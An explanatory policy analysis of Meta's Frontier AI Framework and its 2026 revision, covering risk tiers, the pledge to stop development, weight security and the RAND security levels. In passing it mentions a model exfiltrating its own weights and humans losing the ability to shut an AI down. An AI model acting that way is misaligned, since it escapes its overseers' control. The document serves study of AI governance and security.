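# Meta's Frontier AI Framework: its pledges to stop development of critical-risk models and secure their weights

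## What did Meta promise in 2025, and why must model weights be protected?

The Frontier AI Framework is a voluntary safety policy that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, published in February 2025 for its most advanced AI models. It sorted models into three risk tiers and set out measures for each. For a model in the top tier, Meta pledged to restrict access to a few experts, protect the model against theft, and stop development if it could not reduce the risk. In April 2026, Meta replaced the framework with a second version under a new name, which changed the headline measure for the top tier from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations".

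By December 2025 twelve developers had published frontier AI safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023. Eleven of the twelve policies covered the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Only eight, including Meta's, included conditions for halting development.

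The 2025 framework covered two kinds of catastrophe, cyberattacks and attacks with chemical or biological weapons. For each, Meta (2025) wrote threat scenarios, which briefly described how someone could use a model on the path to catastrophe. In one, a model automates an entire attack on a fully patched corporate network, from the break-in to the theft of the company's most valuable secrets, far more cheaply or quickly than criminals can manage today. A model's risk tier depended on how much it would contribute to such a scenario. Meta reserved the "critical" tier for a model that would uniquely enable a scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model.

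| Tier in the 2025 framework | Headline measure |
|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development |
| High | Do not release |
| Moderate | Release |

All three measures depend on Meta still controlling the model when it makes the decision. If someone else already has a copy, stopping development or cancelling a release does not protect anyone from it, which is why the weights must be secured.

### What weights are, and what a thief gains

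During training, a model makes predictions from enormous amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights slightly each time to improve the next predictions. When training ends, the weights encode nearly all of the model's abilities. They are stored in files, which anyone with access can copy. Exfiltration means unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's systems, whether by an outsider, an employee or the model itself.

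Stealing a model's weights lets a thief run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the standard work on the subject, published in 2024 by the US research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Rebuilding the model independently would take the data, hardware and know-how that went into it, whereas a thief needs only the hardware to run the weights and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into). RAND thought a thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. Those prices are old by now, but the argument depends on the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running it.

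Theft also removes most of the developer's protections. Companies filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for misuse, and train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Someone with a stolen copy can run it without filters or monitoring and can train it further until it stops refusing. Magic, a developer of coding models, acknowledged in a safety policy quoted by METR that the effectiveness of such measures is "generally contingent on the models being securely in our possession".

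Weights are at least easier to guard than some other secrets. A leading model's files run to terabytes, so a security team can hope to notice an unusual transfer of that size, and most employees can work through an interface that doesn't let them read the full weights. The architecture is a much smaller piece of information that many engineers need to know and can memorize. RAND chose to concentrate on weights partly for this reason. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since extended the approach to research methods, listing 44 ways an attacker could obtain them, some as simple as a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A company could therefore protect its weights perfectly and still lose much of what a rival would need to build a similar model.

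### Why nobody can recall a published model

A developer can sell access to a model while keeping the weights on its own servers. Customers send text to those servers and receive text back, and the developer can tighten a filter overnight, close an abusive account, or withdraw the model. In an open release, the company posts the weights online for anyone to download. It can later take down the download page, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines, and a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it.

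RAND left published models out of its study because securing any particular copy has no value once the weights are public. A pledge to protect weights is therefore meaningful only for a model that the developer is withholding or has not yet released.

This makes Meta unusual among companies with such policies, because in 2025 it was committed to giving weights away. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the framework, said that "open sourcing AI is not optional" and called it essential to American leadership in technology, economic growth and national security. In the framework, Meta said that it intended to continue releasing models openly. It argued that this improves safety because independent researchers can test a model that anyone can download, and the company learns about risks its own staff may have missed.

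This argument has some merit, since outside testing of a closed model depends on what access the company gives. But the testing Meta had in mind comes after publication. If outsiders discover that a model is more dangerous than Meta believed, the finding can be used to improve the next model and warn potential victims, but Meta cannot recall the current one. Its decision to put a model in the moderate tier, where the headline measure was "Release", could therefore be irreversible, whereas a company with only closed models could reverse the same decision.

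Meta recognised that the form of release affects the risk. Its 2025 risk assessment took account of whether the company planned to use a model internally, give it a limited release, or release it in full. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta belongs, likewise describes the three tiers as judgements about a model in its proposed deployment context. On that reading, a model could be acceptable if users reach it only through an interface but unacceptable if they can download its weights.

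Meta had already seen a restricted release become public. In early 2023 it offered the weights of its first LLaMA large language model only to researchers whose applications it had approved. Within weeks copies were circulating online, and The Verge reported the leak on 8 March 2023. RAND cites that report, and another about a model from the French company Mistral, when it notes that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had "irreversibly leaked". The LLaMA leak is weak evidence about how well Meta guards its own computers, because once approved researchers held copies, the company's internal security no longer determined who else could get one.

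### The commitments Meta signed in Seoul

Meta wrote the framework partly to meet a pledge. In May 2024 it was one of sixteen organisations to sign voluntary commitments announced at an international summit in Seoul. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each signatory to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit. Meta's framework is dated 3 February 2025, about a week before that summit opened in Paris.

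The main features of Meta's document follow from the Seoul text. Signatories agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it, and to describe what they would do if a model reached one. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. Meta's version of this commitment was "Stop development". Meta also adopted the Seoul text's limit on scope. Both documents apply only to models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, so neither covers a weaker model, even if its developer handles it carelessly.

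The signatories made two promises about model weights. They would invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", and they would explain how they planned to keep risks within their thresholds, for example through "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". Because these promises cover only unreleased weights, a company may still publish weights if it judges the risk acceptable. The governments and companies did not specify whether "robust" controls must stop an intelligence service or only an amateur.

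### The RAND scale

RAND's five security levels are the most widely used answer to that question. RAND defines each level by the strongest attacker a system at that level should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort or without singling out the developer |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as employees |
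| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, chiefly state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how much priority the attacker gives the target. A developer at SL4 should withstand a major state's cyber operations when it is one of many targets, and a developer at SL5 should withstand them even when it is the state's top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a later attempt to turn the top level into concrete requirements, describes attackers with state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything publicly known, and claims only that an SL5 system "could plausibly thwart" them.

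The levels are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies, eight of whom worked in information security. It then compiled a list of attack methods and asked experts how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. Methods generally needed evidence of successful real-world use to be listed. RAND also included some that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, and a few that several of them vouched for without public proof. The experts sometimes disagreed sharply, and RAND treats its classes of attacker as points along a continuum. A level is best read as a claim about which attackers should fail to get in, which is still much more informative than "robust".

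Outsiders largely have to guess where companies stand on the scale. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on parts of SL4, but she said that none of this is publicly stated. If she is right, the typical developer could not count on keeping its weights from a determined criminal syndicate, let alone a state. Meta did not assign a RAND level to any of its three tiers in 2025, so placing its pledges on the scale requires further interpretation.

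### From version 1.1 to version 2.0

The February 2025 document is version 1.1, and no known public account explains how it differs from a version 1.0. The difference was probably minor, because Meta called version 1.1 the "first iteration" of the framework and version 2.0 the second, without counting a separate 1.0.

Version 2.0, dated 7 April 2026, has a new title, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It adds loss of control as a category of catastrophe, in which humans lose the ability to direct or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain it. Meta also promised to publish a report on the risks and safeguards of each frontier model it releases, whether open or closed. The first report covered Muse Spark, and Meta presented it with the new framework on 8 April.

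The Seoul signatories had allowed for such revisions, provided that a company was open about them and gave its reasons. Meta announced the new version on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calling it "significantly updated and more rigorous" and saying that more capable and more personalised AI made security and user protection more important than ever. The announcement described the wider range of risks, the stronger process for deployment decisions and the new reports, but did not mention or explain the removal of "Stop development". Readers had to compare the two tables of risk tiers to find that change.

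Meta appears not to have published any version later than 2.0 as of early October 2026. It pledged to review the framework at least once a year, so the next review is due by April 2027.

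## When would a Meta model count as critical?

Meta's strictest promises, including the pledge to stop development, applied only to models that the company itself had placed in the critical tier. In 2025, a model qualified for that tier only if it met three conditions. It had to have every ability that Meta considered essential to one of its threat scenarios, the scenario had to be one that would not occur without the model, and Meta had to have found no way to reduce the risk enough in the kind of release it was planning.

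### How Meta would assign a tier

The process began before training, when Meta would set out the model's expected capabilities, intended uses and computing needs, then compare these with those of its own and other companies' models. The closest matches formed a "reference class", which helped staff judge whether the model was developing as expected and which tests to run. If they expected it to be well beyond the most advanced existing models, they would also do advance threat modelling, a structured search for ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe.

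Meta identified six catastrophic outcomes. Three involved cyberattacks: an automated break-in at a well-protected company, the automated discovery and exploitation of serious unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them, and fraud that does widespread economic damage. The other three involved weapons: the spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill, the spread of high-impact biological weapons to skilled groups, and the development of biological weapons with new properties. For each threat scenario, Meta identified "enabling capabilities", the abilities a model would need to carry it out. Its published example for the break-in was solving complex hacking-competition puzzles at a professional level. Meta withheld the full lists while it worked out how to balance transparency against security.

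Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Meta planned to run its initial tests on a first checkpoint, mainly to rule out danger. If the model fell short on the enabling capabilities, training would continue while staff monitored its progress. If it had all of them to a sufficient standard, Meta would then test whether it could uniquely enable the scenario. Testers would give the model the sort of software tools a particular attacker might add, and could take into account the attacker's budget and access to computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory.

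The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding, independent safety evaluations, objected early on to the requirement for all of the enabling capabilities. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), it argued that a model that helped with only one important step of an attack would escape some of the safeguards. This objection is sound for the critical tier but weaker for the high tier, which a model could reach by significantly improving performance on key tasks without being able to carry out a whole scenario.

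Finally, Meta would consider whether it could mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", a step it described in two ways. In one passage, Meta wrote that it would classify a model as critical if the model would uniquely enable a scenario, and would stop development if it also could not mitigate the risk. In its table of tiers, a model was critical only if Meta also could not mitigate the risk.

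As the table is worded, Meta could keep a model out of the critical tier by choosing a narrower release. That might prevent misuse by the public, but it does nothing about theft, since a thief would get the weights regardless of the release plan. A model that Meta had judged too dangerous to publish could therefore fall outside the tier with the tightest limits on access.

### The route from critical to high

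A model that met the "uniquely enable" test could still leave the critical tier, because each of Meta's 2025 scenarios described only an essential part of the path to a catastrophe. Meta reasoned that if a model could not enable that part, nobody could use it to bring about the catastrophe. If the model could enable it, some other obstacle might still prevent the catastrophe.

Meta would therefore pause development and run a new threat modelling exercise to look for remaining obstacles. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as threat scenarios and retest the model. A model that could not overcome the new obstacles could move to the high tier in the revised framework. If Meta found none, the model would stay critical.

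There is a reasonable case for this, because halting work over a danger that something else reliably blocks would lose the company a useful model without improving safety. But the procedure let Meta change its thresholds in response to the model it was trying to classify. Outside experts would take part "where relevant", and nobody outside the company had to agree that the new obstacle was real.

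The definitions are also hard to reconcile. Meta wrote that a high-risk model does not enable *any* scenario that is potentially sufficient for catastrophe, yet this model would still enable the original one. To reclassify the model as high-risk, Meta would have to decide that the original scenario was no longer potentially sufficient, a step it did not describe. Obstacles can also disappear, since a shortage of laboratory skill might stop an attacker this year but not after the next generation of tools arrives. Meta could re-evaluate a model it still controlled, but if it had meanwhile found a way to bring the model down to moderate and published the weights, re-evaluating it would come too late.

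### Who decides, and by what measure

Meta attached no numbers to these judgements in 2025. It wrote that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to give "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift" (the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task). It also could not define a fixed set of scores that would count as sufficient performance on the enabling capabilities. Experts would weigh the evidence, and "senior-level decision-makers", whom Meta did not name, would approve the final assessment of uplift.

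Judgement can work better than a precise numerical threshold, because tests of AI models go out of date quickly and a poorly chosen score could let a dangerous model through while looking objective. But relying on judgement meant that nobody outside Meta could predict which tier a given set of test results would lead to, or show afterwards that the company had chosen the wrong one. Meta also had a strong commercial interest in the answer, and its own employees made the choice.

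### The dispute over "uniquely"

"Uniquely" was the most contested word in the 2025 definition. The Center for AI Policy asked whether a model would still count as critical if another model could do the same thing, or if a small group of human experts could design the weapon without AI.

Meta had a fairly good answer to the objection that human experts can already cause some of these outcomes. It considered only outcomes that were "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve them with existing tools at the described scale, for the described cost, or with the described kind of attacker. One of its biological outcomes concerned people of low or moderate skill, so it could be net new even if experts can already achieve it. Several of the cyber scenarios specified a cost well below the black-market price, so they could also qualify even though hackers are available for hire.

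But if the price is part of the scenario, the high and critical tiers start to overlap. Suppose criminals can already carry out a certain attack for a million dollars, and a new model brings the price down to ten thousand. Meta could call this significant uplift, which would make the model high risk, or it could say that the model uniquely enables a ten-thousand-dollar attack, which would make it critical.

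The "net new" criterion makes Meta's position on rival models worse. "Existing tools and resources" would include other companies' AI, and Meta said so explicitly when it defined uplift studies. In these studies, one group attempts a task with the new model, and a control group attempts it without that model but could use textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". If a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta might find little or no uplift from its own. The outcome might even no longer count as net new, in which case the framework would no longer cover it.

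Meta's better defence was its focus on outcomes. It wanted to prevent particular catastrophes without restricting every capability that might contribute to one, since the same knowledge of biology can help a vaccine researcher and a terrorist. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) also presents outcome-based thresholds as a way to accommodate such dual uses. The argument is that if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding Meta's model gives up its benefits without preventing any harm.

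Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) accept part of this reasoning in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit in London. They think it is generally sensible to measure how much risk a model adds to some baseline, but they are concerned about using a competitor's model as that baseline. Six companies' policies, including Meta's, appeared to permit this. Williams and colleagues took the phrase "this particular model" to make such comparisons central to Meta's approach, but found it unclear how the company applied them.

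They give several reasons why a second dangerous model could add to the total risk even if the first is just as capable. An attacker may not know that the first model can help, or may find it hard to use. The two models may also have different strengths and be more useful together than either alone. And to make the comparison, a company needs to know how capable its competitor's model is and how well that model's safeguards work, which companies often struggle to establish even for their own models.

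The difficulty was greater for Meta because it published weights. Treating a competitor's filtered and monitored service as equivalent to a downloadable model would ignore most of the difference an open release makes. Meta considered deployment context, which gave it grounds to treat the two differently, but it did not say whether it would.

Meta's 2025 wording also left a gap when two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week. Each company can truthfully say that the attack would have been possible without its own model, so neither model "uniquely" enables it, and Meta's would not have counted as critical. Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who falls ill after exposure at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Every mine owner can say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some legal systems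 hold all of them liable.

### The gap between training and classification

Deciding whether a model is critical takes time. The model has weights from the start of training, and an attacker can copy a checkpoint before anyone has tested it. Meta attached its tightest security measures to the critical tier, so its commitment to apply them began only once it had concluded that a model was critical.

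The delay could be substantial. Meta would evaluate a first checkpoint and typically repeat the tests as the model neared or completed training. A model might become dangerously capable between those tests without anyone noticing. Uplift studies and workshops on new threat scenarios also take time to arrange and run. Meta promised to pause development if a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario, but it did not make clear whether the critical tier's access limits would begin with the pause or only after the investigation.

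Even an unfinished checkpoint that passes every safety test may be worth stealing, because a well-resourced thief could continue the training. The sensible precaution is to base security on what the developer expects the model to become, and Meta could have used the forecast from its reference class to do this. But the 2025 framework used that forecast only to choose tests and mitigations. Meta may well have guarded models in training carefully as ordinary practice, but it had made no specific public commitment to do so.

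### What changed in 2026

In version 2.0, Meta gave two ways for a model to count as critical. The first applies before release. A model is critical if its *continued development*, such as training or building software tools around it, could substantially contribute to any threat scenario. The second keeps the old standard for *deployment*, under which a model is critical if releasing it could uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment context. This standard includes new kinds of catastrophic risk that Meta cannot adequately measure or limit.

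"Substantially contribute" means that the model is "a material factor" in the outcome, a much lower bar than being indispensable to it. The same phrase now defines the high tier, but there the contribution comes from deployment, so the high and critical tiers differ mainly in when the danger arises.

Meta's definition is more specific for chemical and biological risks. Critical risk there includes a model that could meaningfully contribute to a threat scenario before full deployment, "including scenarios involving weight exfiltration, internal usage, and model autonomy". Theft, misuse by people inside the company, and harmful action by the model itself can now all affect the classification. Meta has no equivalent sentence for cyberattacks, but the general definition is broad enough to cover a stolen hacking model.

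The revision also makes rival models less relevant. Meta now asks whether an outcome was achievable with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", so a competitor's release can no longer remove an outcome from the framework. Meta also dropped the sentence about a scenario that "would not occur without this particular model" from its definition of "uniquely enabling", which now relies only on the vaguer idea of an "essential controlling factor". The change is incomplete, because the control group in an uplift study may still use existing AI models.

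Meta has also removed the old route for moving a model from critical to high risk, and a critical model can now proceed only if safeguards reduce its risk to moderate or lower. Meta now aims for scenarios that cover the whole path to a catastrophe. It can still add or remove scenarios, but it has promised to publish a justification when it changes the framework.

The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk now assign a model's tier, based on tests that typically use a version without safeguards. For cyberattacks, Meta rates a model moderate or lower if it has less than a 75% chance of solving simple hacking challenges within ten attempts, in every category of challenge. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally rated high until harder tests are complete. There is no comparable figure for the critical tier.

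Meta's claim that the new version is more rigorous therefore has some support on classification. The timing problem is smaller but remains. Meta now acknowledges that strong weight security matters during the development of a potentially catastrophic model, and says it maintains baseline controls for the frontier models it releases. But Meta only has to have the tier-specific measures in place before it considers deployment, which may be months after there are weights to steal.

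### One model under both tests

Suppose Meta trains a model that is unusually good at coaching beginners through difficult laboratory work, and plans to publish its weights. In a trial with harmless tasks, untrained volunteers complete two tasks in ten using textbooks and the internet, and six in ten with Meta's model. A competitor sells access to a model that would also get them to six without its safety filters. These figures are invented to illustrate real choices.

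Under the 2025 test, the answer could depend on how Meta set up the control group. If the control volunteers used the competitor's model with its filters off, they would also complete six tasks. Meta would find no uplift and could rate its model moderate, which would allow its release. If they used the competitor's model as an ordinary customer would, and its filters limited them to two tasks, the volunteers using Meta's model would have completed three times as many.

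If Meta had taken the second approach and concluded that beginners could not carry out the threat scenario without its model, an open release would have made the model critical, because anyone who downloaded the weights could remove the safeguards. Meta could still have avoided that classification in two ways. It could have kept the model inside its own apps, behind filters, and argued from the table's wording that it had mitigated the risk. Or it could have found that beginners still could not obtain some restricted material, added that obstacle to the framework as a new scenario, and moved the model to high.

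Under the 2026 test, the competitor's model matters much less. For chemical and biological risks, Meta says it will, where possible, compare results with a level of performance that would remove a real bottleneck, such as a human expert's. That level stays the same when a competitor releases a new model. If Meta's model helped beginners get close to it, the model would probably be a material factor in the scenario and would be rated at least high risk.

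Whether the model was critical would depend heavily on theft. Someone who stole the weights would get the same help as a customer, without any filters. Read literally, the reference to weight exfiltration could make almost any high-risk biological model critical, because almost any model could be stolen. The more workable reading is that theft counts only when it is reasonably likely. A model's tier then depends partly on Meta's own security, and Meta has not specified which attackers that security must withstand before its officers can leave theft out of the assessment. The boundary between high and critical already matters, because Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) could not rule out a high rating before safeguards for either chemical and biological risks or cyber risks.

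## What did the promise to stop development require?

In its 2025 framework, Meta placed critical-risk models under the heading "Stop development". Under that heading, Meta wrote that it would "pause development" if a model appeared to uniquely enable a threat scenario, and would investigate during the pause whether anything else still prevented the catastrophe. If nothing did, Meta would "not further develop the model" until it had identified adequate safeguards to reduce the risk.

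Meta expected to discover that a model was critical by testing one it had already at least partly trained, and it gave itself two ways to resume work. Press reports mostly followed the heading. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* said development of a critical model "must stop", and Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* said Meta would "stop development altogether". In Brazil, Exame's *Meta quer evitar desenvolver IA de alto risco, aponta relatório interno* went further and reported that Meta would not build such systems at all, which Meta had not promised.

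### From pause to restart

The three phrases are compatible if they describe stages. The pause came first, and apparent danger was enough to trigger it. Meta then had to follow four steps, lettered a to d.

| Step | What Meta would do | Work this involves on the model |
|---|---|---|
| a | Apply mitigations to bring the risk down to moderate, as far as possible | Often fine-tuning, then tests of the result |
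| b | Search for other barriers to the catastrophe through threat modelling | None |
| c | If barriers exist, add them to the framework as new scenarios and reassess the model | Evaluation |
| d | If none exist, keep investigating mitigations, with no further development until adequate ones are identified | Probably fine-tuning and evaluation |

Suppose that halfway through a training run, testers find that a model would let small groups of beginners carry out complex laboratory protocols, one of Meta's biological threat scenarios. Engineers halt the run. In step a, they train the model to refuse dangerous questions and add a filter. In step b, specialists ask whether the same beginners would still fail at some other stage of an attack. If so, in step c Meta writes up that stage as a new scenario and tests the model on it. If the model can't get the beginners past that stage, Meta can move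 it down to the high tier. In 2025 Meta barred the release of high-risk models but not their further training, so the run could then resume even if the refusals and the filter didn't work.

The longer halt in step d would begin only if the specialists found no remaining barrier, and it would end once Meta had identified adequate mitigations. Taken literally, that is a low bar, because a team can identify a promising safeguard well before building it or showing that it works. Meta also wanted its mitigations to reduce the risk to moderate, but only "to the extent possible". Development would stop permanently only if Meta never found either a barrier or a safeguard that it considered adequate.

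### Why a literal stop would block its own remedy

Meta defined development as "training, fine-tuning, and evaluating" a model before its release. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples, came first in Meta's list of possible mitigations. A literal stop would therefore have prevented staff from carrying out most of the procedure, including training the model to refuse dangerous requests (step a) and reassessing it (step c). They could still have held the threat modelling workshops (step b).

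The other mitigations on the list were misuse filters, checks against sanctions lists, blocking by country, and a staged release. Engineers can build a filter without changing the model's weights, but to test whether it catches dangerous answers they have to run the model and examine its output, which is evaluation. Filters are also of little use in an open release, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter. For the open releases Meta preferred in 2025, the safeguards would have to be built into the weights, which requires training.

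The procedure makes sense if "stop development" meant stopping work intended to make the model more capable, while safety training and testing continued. Step d is good evidence for this reading, since Meta planned to "continue to investigate mitigations" while it was not further developing the model. Meta also planned to let a small number of experts keep access to a critical model, and they would presumably have continued some work on it.

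This reading requires someone to separate safety work from capability work, which can be difficult because the same training methods serve both purposes. Training a model to follow instructions more carefully may make it better at refusing, but also more useful to anyone who gets past the refusals. Even testing can add capability, because Meta planned to equip models with the kinds of tools an attacker might add. Meta could have required retesting the model after every round of safety training and discarding any version that had become better at the dangerous task, but it set no such rule.

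A halt on development would also not have prevented staff from *using* the model. The experts who still had access could have asked it to write code or plan experiments for its successor, and none of this would have counted as training, fine-tuning or evaluating the critical model. Meta's evaluations were to consider whether a model could speed up AI research, but Meta did not connect this to its promise to stop development.

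### What Meta left out in 2025

Meta set no deadline for starting the pause after a worrying result or for completing the investigation. It could have promised to halt training within, say, a day of the result. Training hardware is expensive to leave idle, so managers have a reason to wait for one more test before pausing and, once they have paused, to look hard for a barrier. A maximum length for the pause would have been a bad idea, since it would force a restart even if no one had solved the problem.

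Meta also did not say in the framework who could order a stop or a restart. It said only that a "leadership team" would decide whether to approve a release.

Meta did not promise to tell a government, an auditor or the public that it had stopped work on a model. Exame pointed out that the whole approach had no external validation. Under step c, outsiders might have had a clue, because Meta would have added new threat scenarios to a public document. They would have had no such clue in the more serious case, where Meta found no barriers and the model stayed critical.

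The pledge also applied to "the model", but Meta saves several versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and it did not explain whether a stop would cover the earlier ones. Going back to a checkpoint from before the dangerous ability appeared, and continuing with different training data, could be a sensible way to remove the danger or a way to carry on with much the same project. A developer could also use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The 2025 framework covered only models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so a distilled model that was weaker overall but had kept the dangerous skill might have fallen outside it.

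Meta had no rule on deletion either. A stopped model remains worth stealing for as long as its weights exist. Deleting every copy would end the risk of theft, but it would also end the research into mitigations that step d required, which was a good reason not to make deletion automatic. A promise to delete redundant copies and keep a record of the rest would have burdened Meta much less.

*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where catastrophic risks are a major interest, described the commitment as "very high-level" and compared it to OpenAI's equivalent policy. It also called the mitigations "not promising, insofar as they're detailed". The second criticism is important because Meta could end a stop in development on its own judgement that a mitigation was adequate.

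### From "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

Version 2.0 replaced this procedure in April 2026. Meta left the change out of its announcement but recorded it in a log on the last page of the new framework. According to the log, Meta changed the critical tier from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", the high tier from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the moderate tier from "Release" to "Deploy". Meta wrote there that all the tiers "now permit proceeding", provided that it has validated mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

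The word "now" overstates the change for critical models, because in 2025 Meta could already resume work on one after it had identified adequate mitigations. The new version has no separate pause for an investigation and no lettered steps. In the 2025 introduction, Meta wrote that if a model was critical and it could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development and implement the measures outlined in Table 1". In 2026 Meta removed the words "stop development and", so what happens depends on the table.

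Meta does not appear to have explained publicly why it dropped the promise to stop development. It has promised to justify future updates in the change log, but the entry for version 2.0 only lists the changes. The new wording seems to have drawn little outside reaction, especially compared with the coverage of the original pledge.

The wording may have changed again. In *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), the October announcement of its newest models, Meta said it trains and releases its most capable models under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". It did not say whether this was a new name for version 2.0 or a new set of rules.

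### Locked weights and continued work

Meta comes closest to giving a reason for stopping development in a passage about security in version 2.0. It wrote that the measures a critical model needs, including "strictly scoping down access to model weights", are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development requires a broader team to interact with the model.

Restricting access to a model's weights conflicts with continuing to develop it. The 2025 framework largely avoided this conflict because it paired Meta's limits on access with a halt in development. Building a frontier model takes many people, including those who prepare the data, keep the hardware running, diagnose failures and test the results. If only a few experts can access the model, most of the others cannot do their jobs. A company that wants to keep training has to give more people access,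 and an attacker could bribe, threaten or hack any of them.

But "incompatible" is probably too strong. RAND observed in its study of weight security that most employees can work with a model through an interface that does not let them read the full weights. Meta could let a large team send training jobs and tests to a locked system while only a handful of people could copy the weights. This would take engineering effort and slow the work down, and the staff who maintained the system might still need deeper access. Meta did not discuss this option.

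If Meta is right about the conflict, its new heading is misleading, because securing a critical model's weights tightly enough stops development even if no one orders a stop. In the same passage, Meta wrote that it will continue only after it has completed its risk assessments and has safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta would then secure the weights, halt development, find and test safeguards, and loosen security before resuming. Apart from the route through newly discovered barriers, this is close to the most sensible reading of the 2025 procedure.

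That sequence might not work for a model whose main danger is theft. Training a model to refuse and filtering its answers can stop ordinary customers from misusing it, but a thief can undo both. Restricting access lowers the chance of theft, but relaxing the restriction to resume work raises it again. To avoid this, Meta would have to remove the dangerous ability from the weights or develop security that protects them while a large team works on the model. Removing the ability may damage useful abilities that depend on the same knowledge, and Meta suggested that such security was not possible.

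Meta also left its definition of development unchanged, so the rule is still circular. Read literally, the rule lets Meta continue development only after completing its risk assessments, but Meta cannot complete them without evaluating the model, which counts as development. The rule still works only if safety testing does not count as development.

### Two conditions for continuing

In 2026, Meta gave two different conditions for continuing to develop a critical-risk model. Under the table of tiers, it may proceed "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels". Under the text that follows, it needs safeguards that it has "defined, implemented and validated to reduce risk to the moderate or lower risk threshold".

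The second condition is fairly demanding. A moderate model is one that could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario in any plausible form of deployment or development. The safeguards must exist and Meta must have checked that they work, whereas in 2025 it only had to identify them. The first condition could mean almost anything, because Meta did not define "acceptable" in its list of terms.

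Meta may use "acceptable" risk to mean moderate or lower risk. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* assessed that model's deployment in the Meta AI assistant as presenting "acceptable levels of residual risks". That deployment was subject to Version 2.0's requirement that a high-risk or critical model be reduced to moderate risk or lower before deployment, so "acceptable" in the report should mean moderate at most. The change log also gives moderate or lower as the condition for every tier.

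On the other hand, Meta wrote "moderate or lower" in the table's sentence on deployment, directly above the one on development. Readers would normally expect different phrases in neighbouring sentences to mean different things. A looser standard during development is also plausible, since a model that only Meta's staff can use may pose less risk than the same model in public hands.

The difference would matter for a model that was still high-risk after Meta had done all it could. The stricter condition would require Meta to stop development, while the looser one would let its executives decide that the remaining risk was acceptable inside the company and keep training. The stricter reading has more support because it appears in the fuller explanation and again in the log. But the introduction refers readers to the table, and if Meta were under commercial pressure, it could rely on the table's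 wording without obviously breaking its pledge.

### A weaker pledge or a more usable one

The change from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations" looks like a retreat because it makes continuing development the default. Under the old heading, everyone, including Meta's own staff, could see that the company would stop by default, and anyone who wanted to restart had to show that something had changed. It would also be harder to hold Meta publicly to the new heading, since almost any developer can claim to be applying mitigations.

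The case for the new version is that the old promise might never have applied to any model. Under the old version, Meta would stop only if a model was indispensable to a threat scenario. Now a model can be critical if its continued development could be a material factor in one. A conditional halt that applies to several models may prevent more harm than a strict one that never applies. On the stricter reading of the new version, Meta still has to halt when it cannot reduce the risk enough. That would also be consistent with the commitment Meta signed in Seoul not to develop a model whose risk it cannot keep within its threshold. Meta cited the Seoul commitments in the scope section of the 2025 framework but not in the corresponding section of version 2.0.

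Meta also filled some of the gaps in the old procedure. The two officers who assign a model's tier, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, are now responsible for the whole evaluation and mitigation process. Meta presumes that a minor modification, such as light fine-tuning or a new tool, leaves a model in the same tier. The rules now apply to any new model likely to be at least as advanced as one Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, so they are more likely than before to cover a distilled model. The framework still has no deadlines and no rules on deletion or old checkpoints.

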